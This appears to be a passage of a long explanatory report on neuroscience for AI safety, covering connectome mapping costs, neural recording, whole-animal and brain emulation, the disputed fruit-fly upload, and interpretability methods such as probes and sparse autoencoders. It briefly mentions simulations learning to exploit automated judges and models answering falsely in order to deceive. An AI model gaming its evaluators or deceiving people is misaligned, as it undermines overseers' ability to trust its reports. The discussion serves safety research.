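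The software makes two kinds of mistake. It splits one neuron into pieces, or it merges two neurons into one, which gives each of them the other's connections. Both can happen at many points along a long, thin axon. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully tracing about 1,500 neurons in one recent mouse dataset took years of human work and more than a million corrections. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons.

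The usual cost estimates come from a 2023 report by the medical charity Wellcome. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the report's main figures. Imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

The Amaranth roadmap, citing the same report, estimates that proofreading would take 300,000 to a million person-years and more than 97% of the project's budget, but the summary page of Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* gives about 100,000 person-years. The fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years to proofread, and a mouse's is about 6,500 times larger, so simple scaling gives a rough figure of 215,000 person-years.

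The roadmap's estimate of $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain comes from the same kind of scaling. A human brain has about 2,600 times the volume of a mouse's, so Mineault and colleagues multiplied the mouse cost by that ratio. The result is about two years of US economic output. The estimate is a useful reason to change the method, but it is a poor forecast because it assumes that the software never improves.

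*Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that proposes ways to join neuron fragments and checks whether the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. On axons in a piece of mouse cortex, it made a tenth as many errors as earlier systems, and proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. If that held for the whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion would fall to between $83 million and $250 million, about as much as the imaging would cost.

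Google Research seems to make a similar assumption. It calculates that a further 4.4% cut in errors, from training the software on artificial neuron shapes, would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. That implies a total of about 3,600 person-years, which matches an 84-fold reduction from 300,000. At $50,000 a year, though, the work for one mouse would cost $180 million, more than Marblestone and Payne's entire budget.

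### Protein barcodes and expanded tissue

E11 Bio, a philanthropically funded non-profit in California, wants to make most of the proofreading unnecessary by giving neurons labels that software can read. Its method, PRISM, combines these labels with a technique called expansion microscopy. Payne and colleagues carried it out in five steps:

1. They designed 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different tag, and put the gene for each version into its own virus.
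2. They injected the mixture into a mouse's brain. Each neuron caught a random few of the viruses and filled with those proteins. With 18 proteins that can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, possible combinations.
3. They embedded slices of the brain in a gel that swells in water. The tissue expanded fivefold, enough for a light microscope to distinguish details about 35 nanometres apart across the slice and 80 nanometres apart in depth.
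4. They stained the tissue with antibodies for up to six targets, photographed it, washed the antibodies out and started again, for seven rounds in all.
5. They trained software to trace neurons from their barcodes as well as their shapes.

The software uses differences between barcodes to avoid merging neurons that touch, and matching barcodes to rejoin the pieces of a neuron on either side of a damaged or missing slice. Lost slices are a serious problem for electron microscopy, and Payne and colleagues say nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

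In the PRISM pilot study, the software could follow a neuron eight times as far before making an error as it could using a single colour in the same tissue. This figure isn't a comparison with electron microscopy. It also applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled, whereas a connectome needs all of them.

About 80% of the cells in the pilot had a barcode that no other cell there shared. Unique barcodes will be harder to achieve in a whole brain. If 70 million neurons used all 262,143 protein combinations equally, each combination would belong to about 270 neurons. Many of the duplicates would be harmless because the software only compares fragments that lie near each other, but an axon that crosses the brain passes many other cells, some of which could share its barcode. Using 36 proteins would solve this by giving about 69 billion combinations, but E11 Bio would have to design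 the additional proteins and get them into nearly every neuron.

### Why the price estimates differ

The lowest estimate for a mouse connectome, cited in the Amaranth roadmap, is $7 million. It assumes that barcodes eliminate proofreading and that a barcode has 100 proteins, which microscopes would read in about 50 rounds of imaging. The estimate is the marginal cost of mapping one more brain in a laboratory that already has working methods and machines.

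Marblestone and Payne expect each brain to cost $30 million, which is also their $150 million budget divided by five. That average includes the equipment, the staff and the work of making the method reliable. If the lower estimate were right, five mouse brains and $10 million of equipment would cost $45 million, leaving $105 million for everything that estimate omits.

The first brain mapped should cost the most. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) predicted that costs would fall a hundredfold within five years, and that later brains would cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts the conventional cost at $10 billion, so a hundredfold reduction would bring it to $100 million.

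| Estimate for a mouse brain | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | $7 billion to $21 billion, plus imaging | Electron microscopy with human proofreading |
| Payne's hundredfold reduction | About $100 million | The first brain mapped with barcodes |
| Marblestone and Payne | About $30 million | Average over five brains, with equipment and staff |
| Estimate cited in the Amaranth roadmap | $7 million | One more brain, with no proofreading |

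If the first mouse cost $100 million, the proposal would leave $50 million for the other four brains, or $12.5 million each. That would be enough only near the optimistic end of Payne's range.

Data storage and the size of the tree shrew's brain could also push the project over budget. Payne wrote that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so the team would have to compress the data as the microscopes produced it and discard the originals. The tree shrew's brain weighs around 3 grams, several times as much as a mouse's, and could account for more than half of the tissue in the project.

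Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to about $100. Mapping a mouse brain for $30 million would require a further drop to 43 cents per neuron.

### What researchers had mapped by late 2026

E11 Bio's pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of the hippocampus, an area involved in memory. That is one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Payne had planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year, and at that rate the group would need almost five more years to reach a whole mouse brain. The proposal's first-year pilot would have to be a thousand times larger than the published one. In August 2026, E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* page still presented the 2025 study, along with its open data, software and the DNA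 for making the barcodes.

Other groups have made progress on the missing pieces. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* describes LICONN, a method from Google and the Austrian institute ISTA that also expands tissue for light microscopes but doesn't need viruses to make neurons visible. The team automatically reconstructed nearly a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex. They also checked all the fibres, about half a metre in total, in a smaller piece of hippocampus and found that the method worked about as well as electron microscopy. Payne and colleagues see combining barcodes with this kind of staining as a next step. Touchstone (2026), in *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain*, reports on a rival approach in which University of Illinois researchers used molecular barcodes to map connections among thousands of mouse neurons.

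The main public effort in the United States is BRAIN CONNECTS, part of the government's BRAIN Initiative. It began in 2023 with 11 projects and a budget of $150 million, the same amount Marblestone and Payne request. A Harvard-led team is using electron microscopes to map 10 cubic millimetres in and around the mouse hippocampus, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant summary. Google Research, a partner, says this is 2% to 3% of the mouse brain. The grant runs until August 2028.

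These projects are meant to show that mapping a whole mouse brain is feasible, but none has yet produced such a map. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the programme's director writes that the effort "will take many years". The Harvard map will also have limited use for AI safety because it leaves out the hypothalamus and brainstem, where most of the steering circuits are.

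Marblestone and Payne allow two years for their first mouse, but specialists outside E11 Bio expect a slower pace. Sven Dorkenwald, who helped lead the fruit fly map, thinks a complete mouse connectome is 10 to 15 years away, according to McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2026). Wellcome gave the same range in 2023. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fly map, has decided against another giant project. He plans to run smaller comparative studies for researchers without access to the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

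### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The main scientific objection is that a connectome shows which neurons connect, but not what the connections do. Electron microscope images give only indirect evidence of how strong a synapse is, and little about its receptors. They don't show the rules for how synapses change with experience, or the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and oxytocin that can alter the behaviour of many neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure "an unsolved challenge".

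The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the limits of a wiring map. Researchers published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but signals in the living worm don't always spread as expected from the wiring, partly because its neurons also release chemical messengers outside their synapses.

Neuromodulators are especially important for social behaviour. Prairie voles form pairs, but their close relatives, meadow voles, normally don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add a receptor for the hormone vasopressin to part of the forebrain in male meadow voles, and the animals began to prefer their partners. The experiment changed a receptor without rewiring the brain, so a map of connections alone might miss the difference that made the prairie vole worth including.

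Supporters reply that light microscopes can record molecules along with the wiring. In the PRISM pilot, Payne and colleagues stained five synaptic proteins as well as the 18 barcode proteins. They detected about nine million synapses and could tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. The same procedure could in principle label vasopressin receptors, ion channels or markers of cell type, though each new target needs a suitable antibody and space in the staining rounds. A synapse's size also gives some indication of its strength.

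This answers part of the objection. Labels can show where a receptor is, but not when the brain releases the hormone that activates it, or how a hungry animal's circuits differ from a fed one's. The missing learning rules may matter less here than in the cortex because, on Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem is mostly innate. Even so, researchers would have to stimulate or silence a group of cells in a living animal to establish that it produces a reward. The map would help them choose which cells to test.

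Zanichelli and colleagues would instead start by collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, to find out which details a model needs to reproduce a brain's behaviour. Success would help justify large spending on mammals. The drawback for AI safety is that flies and worms lack the mammalian circuits for bonding and parental care that interest Marblestone and Payne. But if researchers can't yet work out what a fly's circuits do from a labelled map, five mammal brains may give them far more data than they can interpret.

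### Whether anyone will pay for it

Nobody appears to have funded the proposal. In August 2026, a year after publishing it, the Institute for Progress was still asking for people to build the projects in its collection. Marblestone and Payne also give Congress reasons to support the project apart from AI safety. They expect the maps to help with research on autism, schizophrenia and depression, which may involve subtle differences in wiring, and with the design of energy-efficient computer chips.

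An existing federal programme might also suit the five-mammal project. Klein (2026), in *NSF Tech Labs to Award Up to $50 Million Per Year*, describes a plan to give independent research teams $10 million to $50 million a year through the kind of flexible contract the proposal calls for. The project needs $30 million a year, and biotechnology and AI are possible topics, according to The Scientist. If the money arrived in 2027 and everything went to plan, the final maps would be ready around 2032, while Byrnes's forecast range for superintelligent brain-like AI begins in 2031.

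## Recording more neurons and simulating whole animals

A wiring map doesn't show when neurons fire, so simulating a brain also requires recordings from living animals. Two of the projects recommended in the Amaranth roadmap, better recording devices and large recordings of natural behaviour, would supply them. The data could improve digital twins of the senses and could also support a simulation of a whole animal, including its brain, body and surroundings. The most ambitious version is an emulation of a human brain, which some safety researchers have long considered a possible route to AI with human values.

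### How quickly recordings are growing

Mineault and colleagues used a language model to find papers that reported large recordings, added the results to existing databases, and fitted a trend to the recordings made since 1990. They found that the number of neurons recorded at once has doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging of glowing cells.

At current rates, recording a hundred times more neurons, which takes about 6.6 doublings, would take 35 years with electrodes and 11 with imaging. Mineault and colleagues think enough funding could shorten the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would reduce the 35 years to 13. If present trends continue, they expect that in 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace and imaging will reach 10 million.

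Imaging records far more neurons than electrodes do, but it samples them more slowly. Electrodes can time a spike to the millisecond. Most imaging tracks calcium, which rises and falls slowly, and typically takes 1 to 30 pictures a second. To account for speed, Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* multiplies the number of neurons by the sampling rate, capped at 200 per second. By that measure, recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons at 20 pictures a second, which produces 20 million data points a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion, or 700 times as many.

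The imaging trend will probably break before it reaches 70 million neurons, although extrapolating from one million gives a date only ten years away. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can image only the outer millimetre or so of a brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. No one has recorded 90% of the neurons at once in any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Despite its small size, the worm is hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and tracking software loses the neurons.

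The roadmap's proposed devices include electrodes that stay in place for long periods and functional ultrasound. Functional ultrasound infers brain activity from changes in blood flow, so it can't separate single neurons, but it covers a wider area than electrodes do. Mineault and colleagues also want wireless recorders for animals that move and interact, cameras that track their bodies in three dimensions, and experimental rooms that programmers can reproduce in a simulation. Voltage imaging, which tracks a neuron's electrical state directly, might one day combine the wide coverage of microscopy with the speed of electrodes. In zebrafish larvae, it has approached recording tens of thousands of neurons fast enough to catch spikes, though only in short sessions.

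Researchers may not need to record every neuron. Many neurons act together, so a smaller number of independent patterns can describe their activity. From existing recordings, Mineault and colleagues estimated about 30 such patterns in the worm, hundreds in the zebrafish larva and, by extrapolation, 10,000 to a million in the mouse. The number of patterns grew as a power of the number of neurons recorded, with exponents between 0.5 and 0.91. Recording a hundred times as many neurons reveals 10 times as many patterns at the lowest exponent and 66 times as many at the highest, so a modest sample captures many of the patterns in the first case but misses most of them in the second. Animals that see and do little during an experiment also show fewer patterns, so the true figures could be higher.

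### The data already in public archives

Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural recordings, but these are very unevenly spread. The largest share by hours comes from people with epilepsy, whom hospitals monitor for about a week at a time with electrodes inside the skull. These electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons. Recordings of single neurons come mostly from animals. In DANDI, one of the main archives, the ten largest datasets account for more than 94% of the neuron-hours. Most of those ten datasets are from mice and zebrafish, and one is from macaques. Brain scans come either from health surveys that scan many people briefly or from a few projects that scan a handful of people for a very long time.

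Researchers hope to make AI safer by copying human values and judgement, but their most detailed data come from fish and mice. There is also little unused public data left, since many models of a single type of recording already train on a large part of what is available for that type. Larger models will need new recordings, datasets that laboratories have kept private, or methods for combining several types of data.

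### Two ways to simulate an animal

Researchers can build a simulation from the top down or from the bottom up. An *embodied digital twin* learns from recordings of brain activity and behaviour, without copying each circuit. Mineault and colleagues describe roughly the following procedure:

1. Train a network to predict the next moment of neural activity from the moments before, much as a language model predicts the next word.
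2. Build a virtual body in a physics simulator. Models of at least part of the body exist for worms, flies, zebrafish larvae, rodents, macaques and people.
3. Give the body senses. A virtual camera can stand in for an eye, but smell and the touch of whiskers are still hard to simulate.
4. Connect the network to the body and continue training in virtual surroundings, so that it can practise situations missing from the recordings.

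The simulation includes a body because an animal's movements change what it senses next, and a network that only continues a recording lacks this feedback. Mineault and colleagues also think the body might make the system safer. They reason that only a small fraction of the systems that could behave intelligently would behave in ways compatible with people, and that each added constraint from neural data, a body or a wiring diagram might rule out more of the others. They admit that this premise is hard to evaluate. A twin would use much the same training methods as a language model, so any extra safety would have to come from the added constraints, which might exclude inaccurate models of an animal without excluding dangerous ones.

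A *biophysical model* starts from the connectome and the physical properties of cells. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a voltage *V* obeys

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

Here *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *V*₀ is the resting voltage, *R* is the cell's resistance, and τ is the time over which the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* resets. The connectome determines which neurons then receive current. More detailed versions divide a neuron into up to several hundred compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour.

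The extra detail takes a lot of computing time. Simulating one second of activity in networks of 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons took about 500 processor-hours. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of a whole mouse brain would take at least 700,000 processor-hours. The detail may not always be worth the extra computing time. One group simulated 230,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex twice, once with about 50,000 of them modeled in detail and once with simple models for all of them, and the results agreed.

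Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating brains with simple model neurons. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates in his essay for Asimov Press that simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 of today's graphics processors and a human brain about 20,000, and that the processors would spend most of their time moving data. A single chip from the 1980s could already run some 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Modellers still lack the right values for their equations. A connectome doesn't determine most of these values, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often fit more than one set of them. They want experimenters to stimulate chosen neurons and measure how the rest respond.

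Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

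### Worms, fish and rats

Researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986 but still haven't emulated the animal. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate it from ion channels up to behaviour. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of the worm's ion channels, so the team borrowed values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, and the virtual worm can crawl in a basic way. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons, and it reproduces the animal's zigzag path. But its connections stay fixed, so it can't learn, whereas real worms learn to associate smells with food or harm.

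Another group trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the worms' biology. The networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks had no body and received no information about what the worms sensed, so they cover only the first step towards an embodied twin.

Gopal Sarma, who had proposed mammalian values as a starting point for AI safety, also worked on OpenWorm. In 2019 he and his colleagues suggested simulating worms, flies and zebrafish in detail to study how intelligence and values emerge in embodied animals.

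Zebrafish larvae may soon provide the best test. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to different tasks, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In March 2025 the team released ZAPBench, a public benchmark of how well models predict the larva's future activity. The team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. With both kinds of data from one animal, modellers could check how much knowing the wiring improves their predictions.

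The most interesting rat result comes from Diego Aldarondo and colleagues, who trained a network to move a virtual rat's body so that it imitated the recorded movements of real rats. Activity in the network resembled activity in the brain areas that control movement in the real rats. This suggests that networks controlling similar bodies tend towards similar solutions, as the argument for embodiment requires. But similar activity is the same kind of evidence that has failed to single out the brain's loss functions, and a virtual rat that moves realistically may have none of a real rat's drives.

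Simulations of larger brains have tested hardware more than biology. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took roughly ten hours to compute. The team had to guess the wiring from a scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has.

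### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

The best simulation of a whole brain so far is of the fruit fly's. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly into a network of about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons with some 50 million connections. They inferred from each neuron's likely neurotransmitter whether it excites or inhibits its targets. When they activated the virtual sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to neurons that real flies need for feeding. The model also reproduced the circuit for cleaning the antennae. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model didn't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

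In early March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom and ate. According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, the company's chief executive then appeared to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views. Futurism reported the company's statement that the emulated brain's own circuits drove the behaviour. It also reported 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, a figure that comes from the earlier brain model rather than the fly in the video.

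The company's own technical account is much more modest. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team explains that it joined Shiu's brain model to a published model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program goes through a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
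2. The brain model updates its activity.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Two of them control turning, another sets walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers move the legs, and the new position changes what the fly senses.

The walking comes from those controllers, which had already learned to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. A fly has more than 1,000 such neurons, but the model uses only a handful. The visual system runs, but the team calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, and so is the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

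Independent researchers also objected that walking by itself is very weak evidence that a model contains a fly's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained a network in between to translate worm signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that a random network joined to the same body might also make it walk. Shiu conceded to the magazine that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He is also a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so its favourable account of fly models isn't independent.

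The Transmitter reported that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts of its model, whereas Eon describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. On Eon's account, the connectome carries signals from dust on the antennae to the grooming neurons, or from sugar to the feeding neurons. Shiu's model had already done this without a body, so the video looked convincing but added little new evidence about the brain.

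Reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed that the Washington team was right to challenge the upload claim, but they found the team's own experiment incomplete. The team had asserted that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's but hadn't tested one. One reviewer added that a worm's neurons can produce rhythms, which walking also needs, so the result might not be as meaningless as the team supposed.

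People who want brain emulation to succeed were among the critics. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had warned the company not to declare an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* called for specific signs, such as the bump of activity that moves around a ring of neurons in a real fly's brain as the animal turns. A faithful model should produce that bump without anyone designing it in.

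### How to tell that a simulation works

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who published the first roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, gave a strict criterion for emulation. If *x*(*t*) is the state of an animal's brain and body, a simulation that starts from *x*(*T*₀) should stay within some small error ε of the real state at every later time. The obvious test is to record an animal, start the simulation from the same point and measure how far the simulation drifts from the recording.

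Mineault and colleagues see a problem with this. Brains may be chaotic, as the weather is, so that a tiny error at the start grows until even an excellent model has the animal in the wrong place. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can describe the climate. A simulation could likewise aim to predict activity over short periods and get the overall pattern right over long ones. One way to compare patterns is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

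*D* = Σ *P*(*i*) ln [*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)]

*P*(*i*) is the share of time the real animal spends in state *i*, and *Q*(*i*) is the simulation's share. Suppose a rat rests 50% of the time, explores 30% and grooms 20%, while its simulation also rests 50% but explores 20% and grooms 30%. Then *D* is 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln 0.67, or about 0.04. *D* is 0 when the shares match exactly, but the simulation could still groom at times when a real rat wouldn't, so the states have to include the circumstances as well as the behaviour.

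In the embodied Turing test, judges look for absurd behavior in a virtual animal. Mineault and colleagues want judges to see the animal in environments it wasn't trained in. They would also test whether it learns, forgets and gets confused the way the real animal does. Automated judges would make the test cheaper, but a simulation trained to satisfy them might learn to exploit their weaknesses.

All these tests mainly measure outputs, and the worm-driven fly shows why that is risky. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want to compare how the model and the animal respond to controlled interference, such as silencing the same neurons in both. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that another control would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the behaviour survives. If a fly with scrambled wiring still grooms when dusty, the real wiring wasn't responsible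 for the grooming.

At the 2024 Foresight workshop, Rao reports, Randal Koene of Carboncopies proposed a platform for testing reconstruction methods before using them on animals. Researchers would try to reconstruct artificial systems whose workings are already known, starting with simple ones, so that they could check their answers, which nobody can do with a brain. His eventual goal is a model of one particular animal that reproduces that animal's own memory.

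### Emulation as a safety plan

A working animal would be a scientific success, but the safety argument concerns people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave three reasons why an emulated human mind might be a safer kind of general AI, and Mineault and colleagues find a flaw in each:

- People have long experience of other people, so they should be able to understand an emulation, and it should understand them. But intuitions about people may fail for a mind that runs much faster than any human.
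- An emulation should inherit human motives and values. These would include aggression and the desire for power.
- Emulation needs enormous investments in scanning and recording equipment, so the world should see it coming and have time to prepare. However, crude emulations could help to build better ones, and progress might then speed up suddenly.

The roadmap also cites a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the neuroscience approach with the greatest impact on AI safety, but also the least technically feasible.

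Schons thinks about $100 million could produce a well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that worked, a first mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He says the mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away. Schons began this research mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but he has become less certain that it will, because AI is developing so quickly.

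Running an emulation would be expensive too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that simulating one human brain with moderately detailed neurons would take about 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a skilled person. The memo describes these estimates, made with the help of an AI model, as rough, but the cost would have to be 40 times lower than estimated to match that of a skilled person.

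The memo's argument about learning is more damaging. Most brain models, like BAAIWorm, have fixed connections. But a mind that has to make careful decisions for months must change as it learns, and the rules for that change depend on chemistry that nobody can yet measure in an intact brain. Small chemical differences affect people noticeably, as when antidepressants change emotional responses or lack of sleep impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might think coherently for a few minutes, then drift into a different personality and lose the good judgement for which that person was chosen.

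The first human emulations probably wouldn't copy a particular person. Schons expects them to be generic because they would combine data from many brains. That weakens Bostrom's first two reasons, because people understand each other partly by knowing individuals, and an average of many brains might not have the values of any of them.

Embodied digital twins aim to provide some of the benefit sooner, at a coarser level of detail. They are more feasible because they don't have to reproduce the brain's internal causes. But Bostrom's case for trusting an emulation in new situations depends on it having human values for the same reasons a person does. A twin that had only learned to match recordings could behave like a considerate person in every situation the recordings covered but, like the language model trained on a diary, make something up in the rest.

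## Using neuroscience methods to interpret AI models

A language model can also go wrong in a situation its training didn't cover. To predict what it will do there, safety researchers need to know how it computes its answers. Neuroscientists face much the same problem, because brains and artificial networks both contain millions or billions of simple units, perform well but are hard to interpret, and transform their inputs over many stages until the inputs are hard to recognise.

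The last proposal in the Amaranth roadmap is to use neuroscience methods on AI models. Mineault and colleagues describe two ways this could reduce risk. Auditors could find problems that nobody thought to test for. They could also tell whether a model gave a false answer because it lacked the knowledge, repeated a common error or meant to deceive. Engineers could then correct the fault by removing or adjusting the parts of the model responsible for it.

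AI researchers have much better access to their networks than neuroscientists have to brains. Even the largest recordings in mammals are partial and noisy, and experimenters can control only a few cells at a time. An AI researcher can read every weight and every activation (the output of a unit for a given input), run the same input again with identical results, and swap one activation for another to see what changes. Many neuroscience methods exist mainly to extract information from scarce, noisy data, so they are of little use for interpreting AI models.

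Brains are easier to study in some respects, though. Neurons with similar jobs often lie close together, which gives researchers a clue to their function. Biologists can also compare related species and follow a circuit as the animal develops. Mineault and colleagues think such evolutionary methods would need substantial changes to work on artificial networks.

### Tuning curves, lesions and decoding

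A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used the same approach on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They generated the images that most excited each unit and collected photographs that did the same. Some units seemed to respond most to curves, so the team tested them with artificial curves of varying angle and curvature. They found a family of units that detect similar curves at different angles. Finally, the team did a check that neuroscientists can't do in an animal. They wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, and the handmade circuit behaved much like the learned one.

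In a lesion study, researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. The AI equivalent is *ablation*, or switching off part of a network. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. When they switched off the heads that copied the name into the answer, other heads did much of the copying instead. So an ablation that has little effect doesn't prove that the network wasn't using the part that was switched off.

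Lesions can also make a part look more important than it is. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced brain areas involved in learned movement in rats and song in birds, and the animals performed badly. But when the same areas were permanently destroyed, the skills largely recovered. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other areas that could support the skills on their own. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites this study, along with work on the limits of decoding.

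In decoding, researchers start with the activity and try to infer what it represents. Neuroscientists might train a classifier to tell from a brain scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house. Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a *probe* and train it on a model's activations. A simple version of either calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

where **x** is the list of activity measurements, **w** and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and *p* is the estimated probability of, say, a face. A decoder can succeed by using information that the system itself ignores. To find out whether the system uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too.

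### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding is the clearest case of an idea that passed from the study of the brain to the study of language models. It began with Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who asked in 1996 why cells in V1 respond to small edges at particular angles. They suggested that the brain describes each scene using only a few patterns from a large collection. For a patch of a photograph **x**, with patterns **d**ᵢ and strengths *a*ᵢ, they minimised

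‖**x** − Σ *a*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*a*ᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty that grows with the total strength of the patterns in use, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 0.1. A description with three patterns at strengths 2, 1 and 1 and an error of 0.3 has a total of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A more accurate one with 40 patterns, each at strength 0.2, and an error of 0.05 has a total of 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85, so the method picks the sparser description. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, and this is the simplest. When they trained the system on natural photographs, it learned patterns that were small edges at various angles, much like those that V1 cells respond to most strongly.

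Interpretability researchers had a different reason to want sparse descriptions. Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than units stores each concept as a combination of units, and that these combinations overlap. Researchers adapted sparse coding to separate them:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each recording is a list of 3,584 numbers, which takes the place of the photograph.
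2. They train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to turn each list into a much longer one that is mostly zeros. DeepMind's smaller autoencoders for this model have about 16,000 entries, called features. A typical formula is **f** = max(0, **Wx** + **b**).
3. The autoencoder rebuilds the original list from the few active features. Training reduces the rebuilding error plus a penalty for activity, as in sparse coding. Olshausen and Field's method solved a new optimisation problem for every patch, whereas the autoencoder finds its answer in one pass.
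4. Researchers, or another language model, look at the passages that activate a feature most and give it a label.
5. They test the label by strengthening the feature while the model runs. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude steered conversations back to the bridge.

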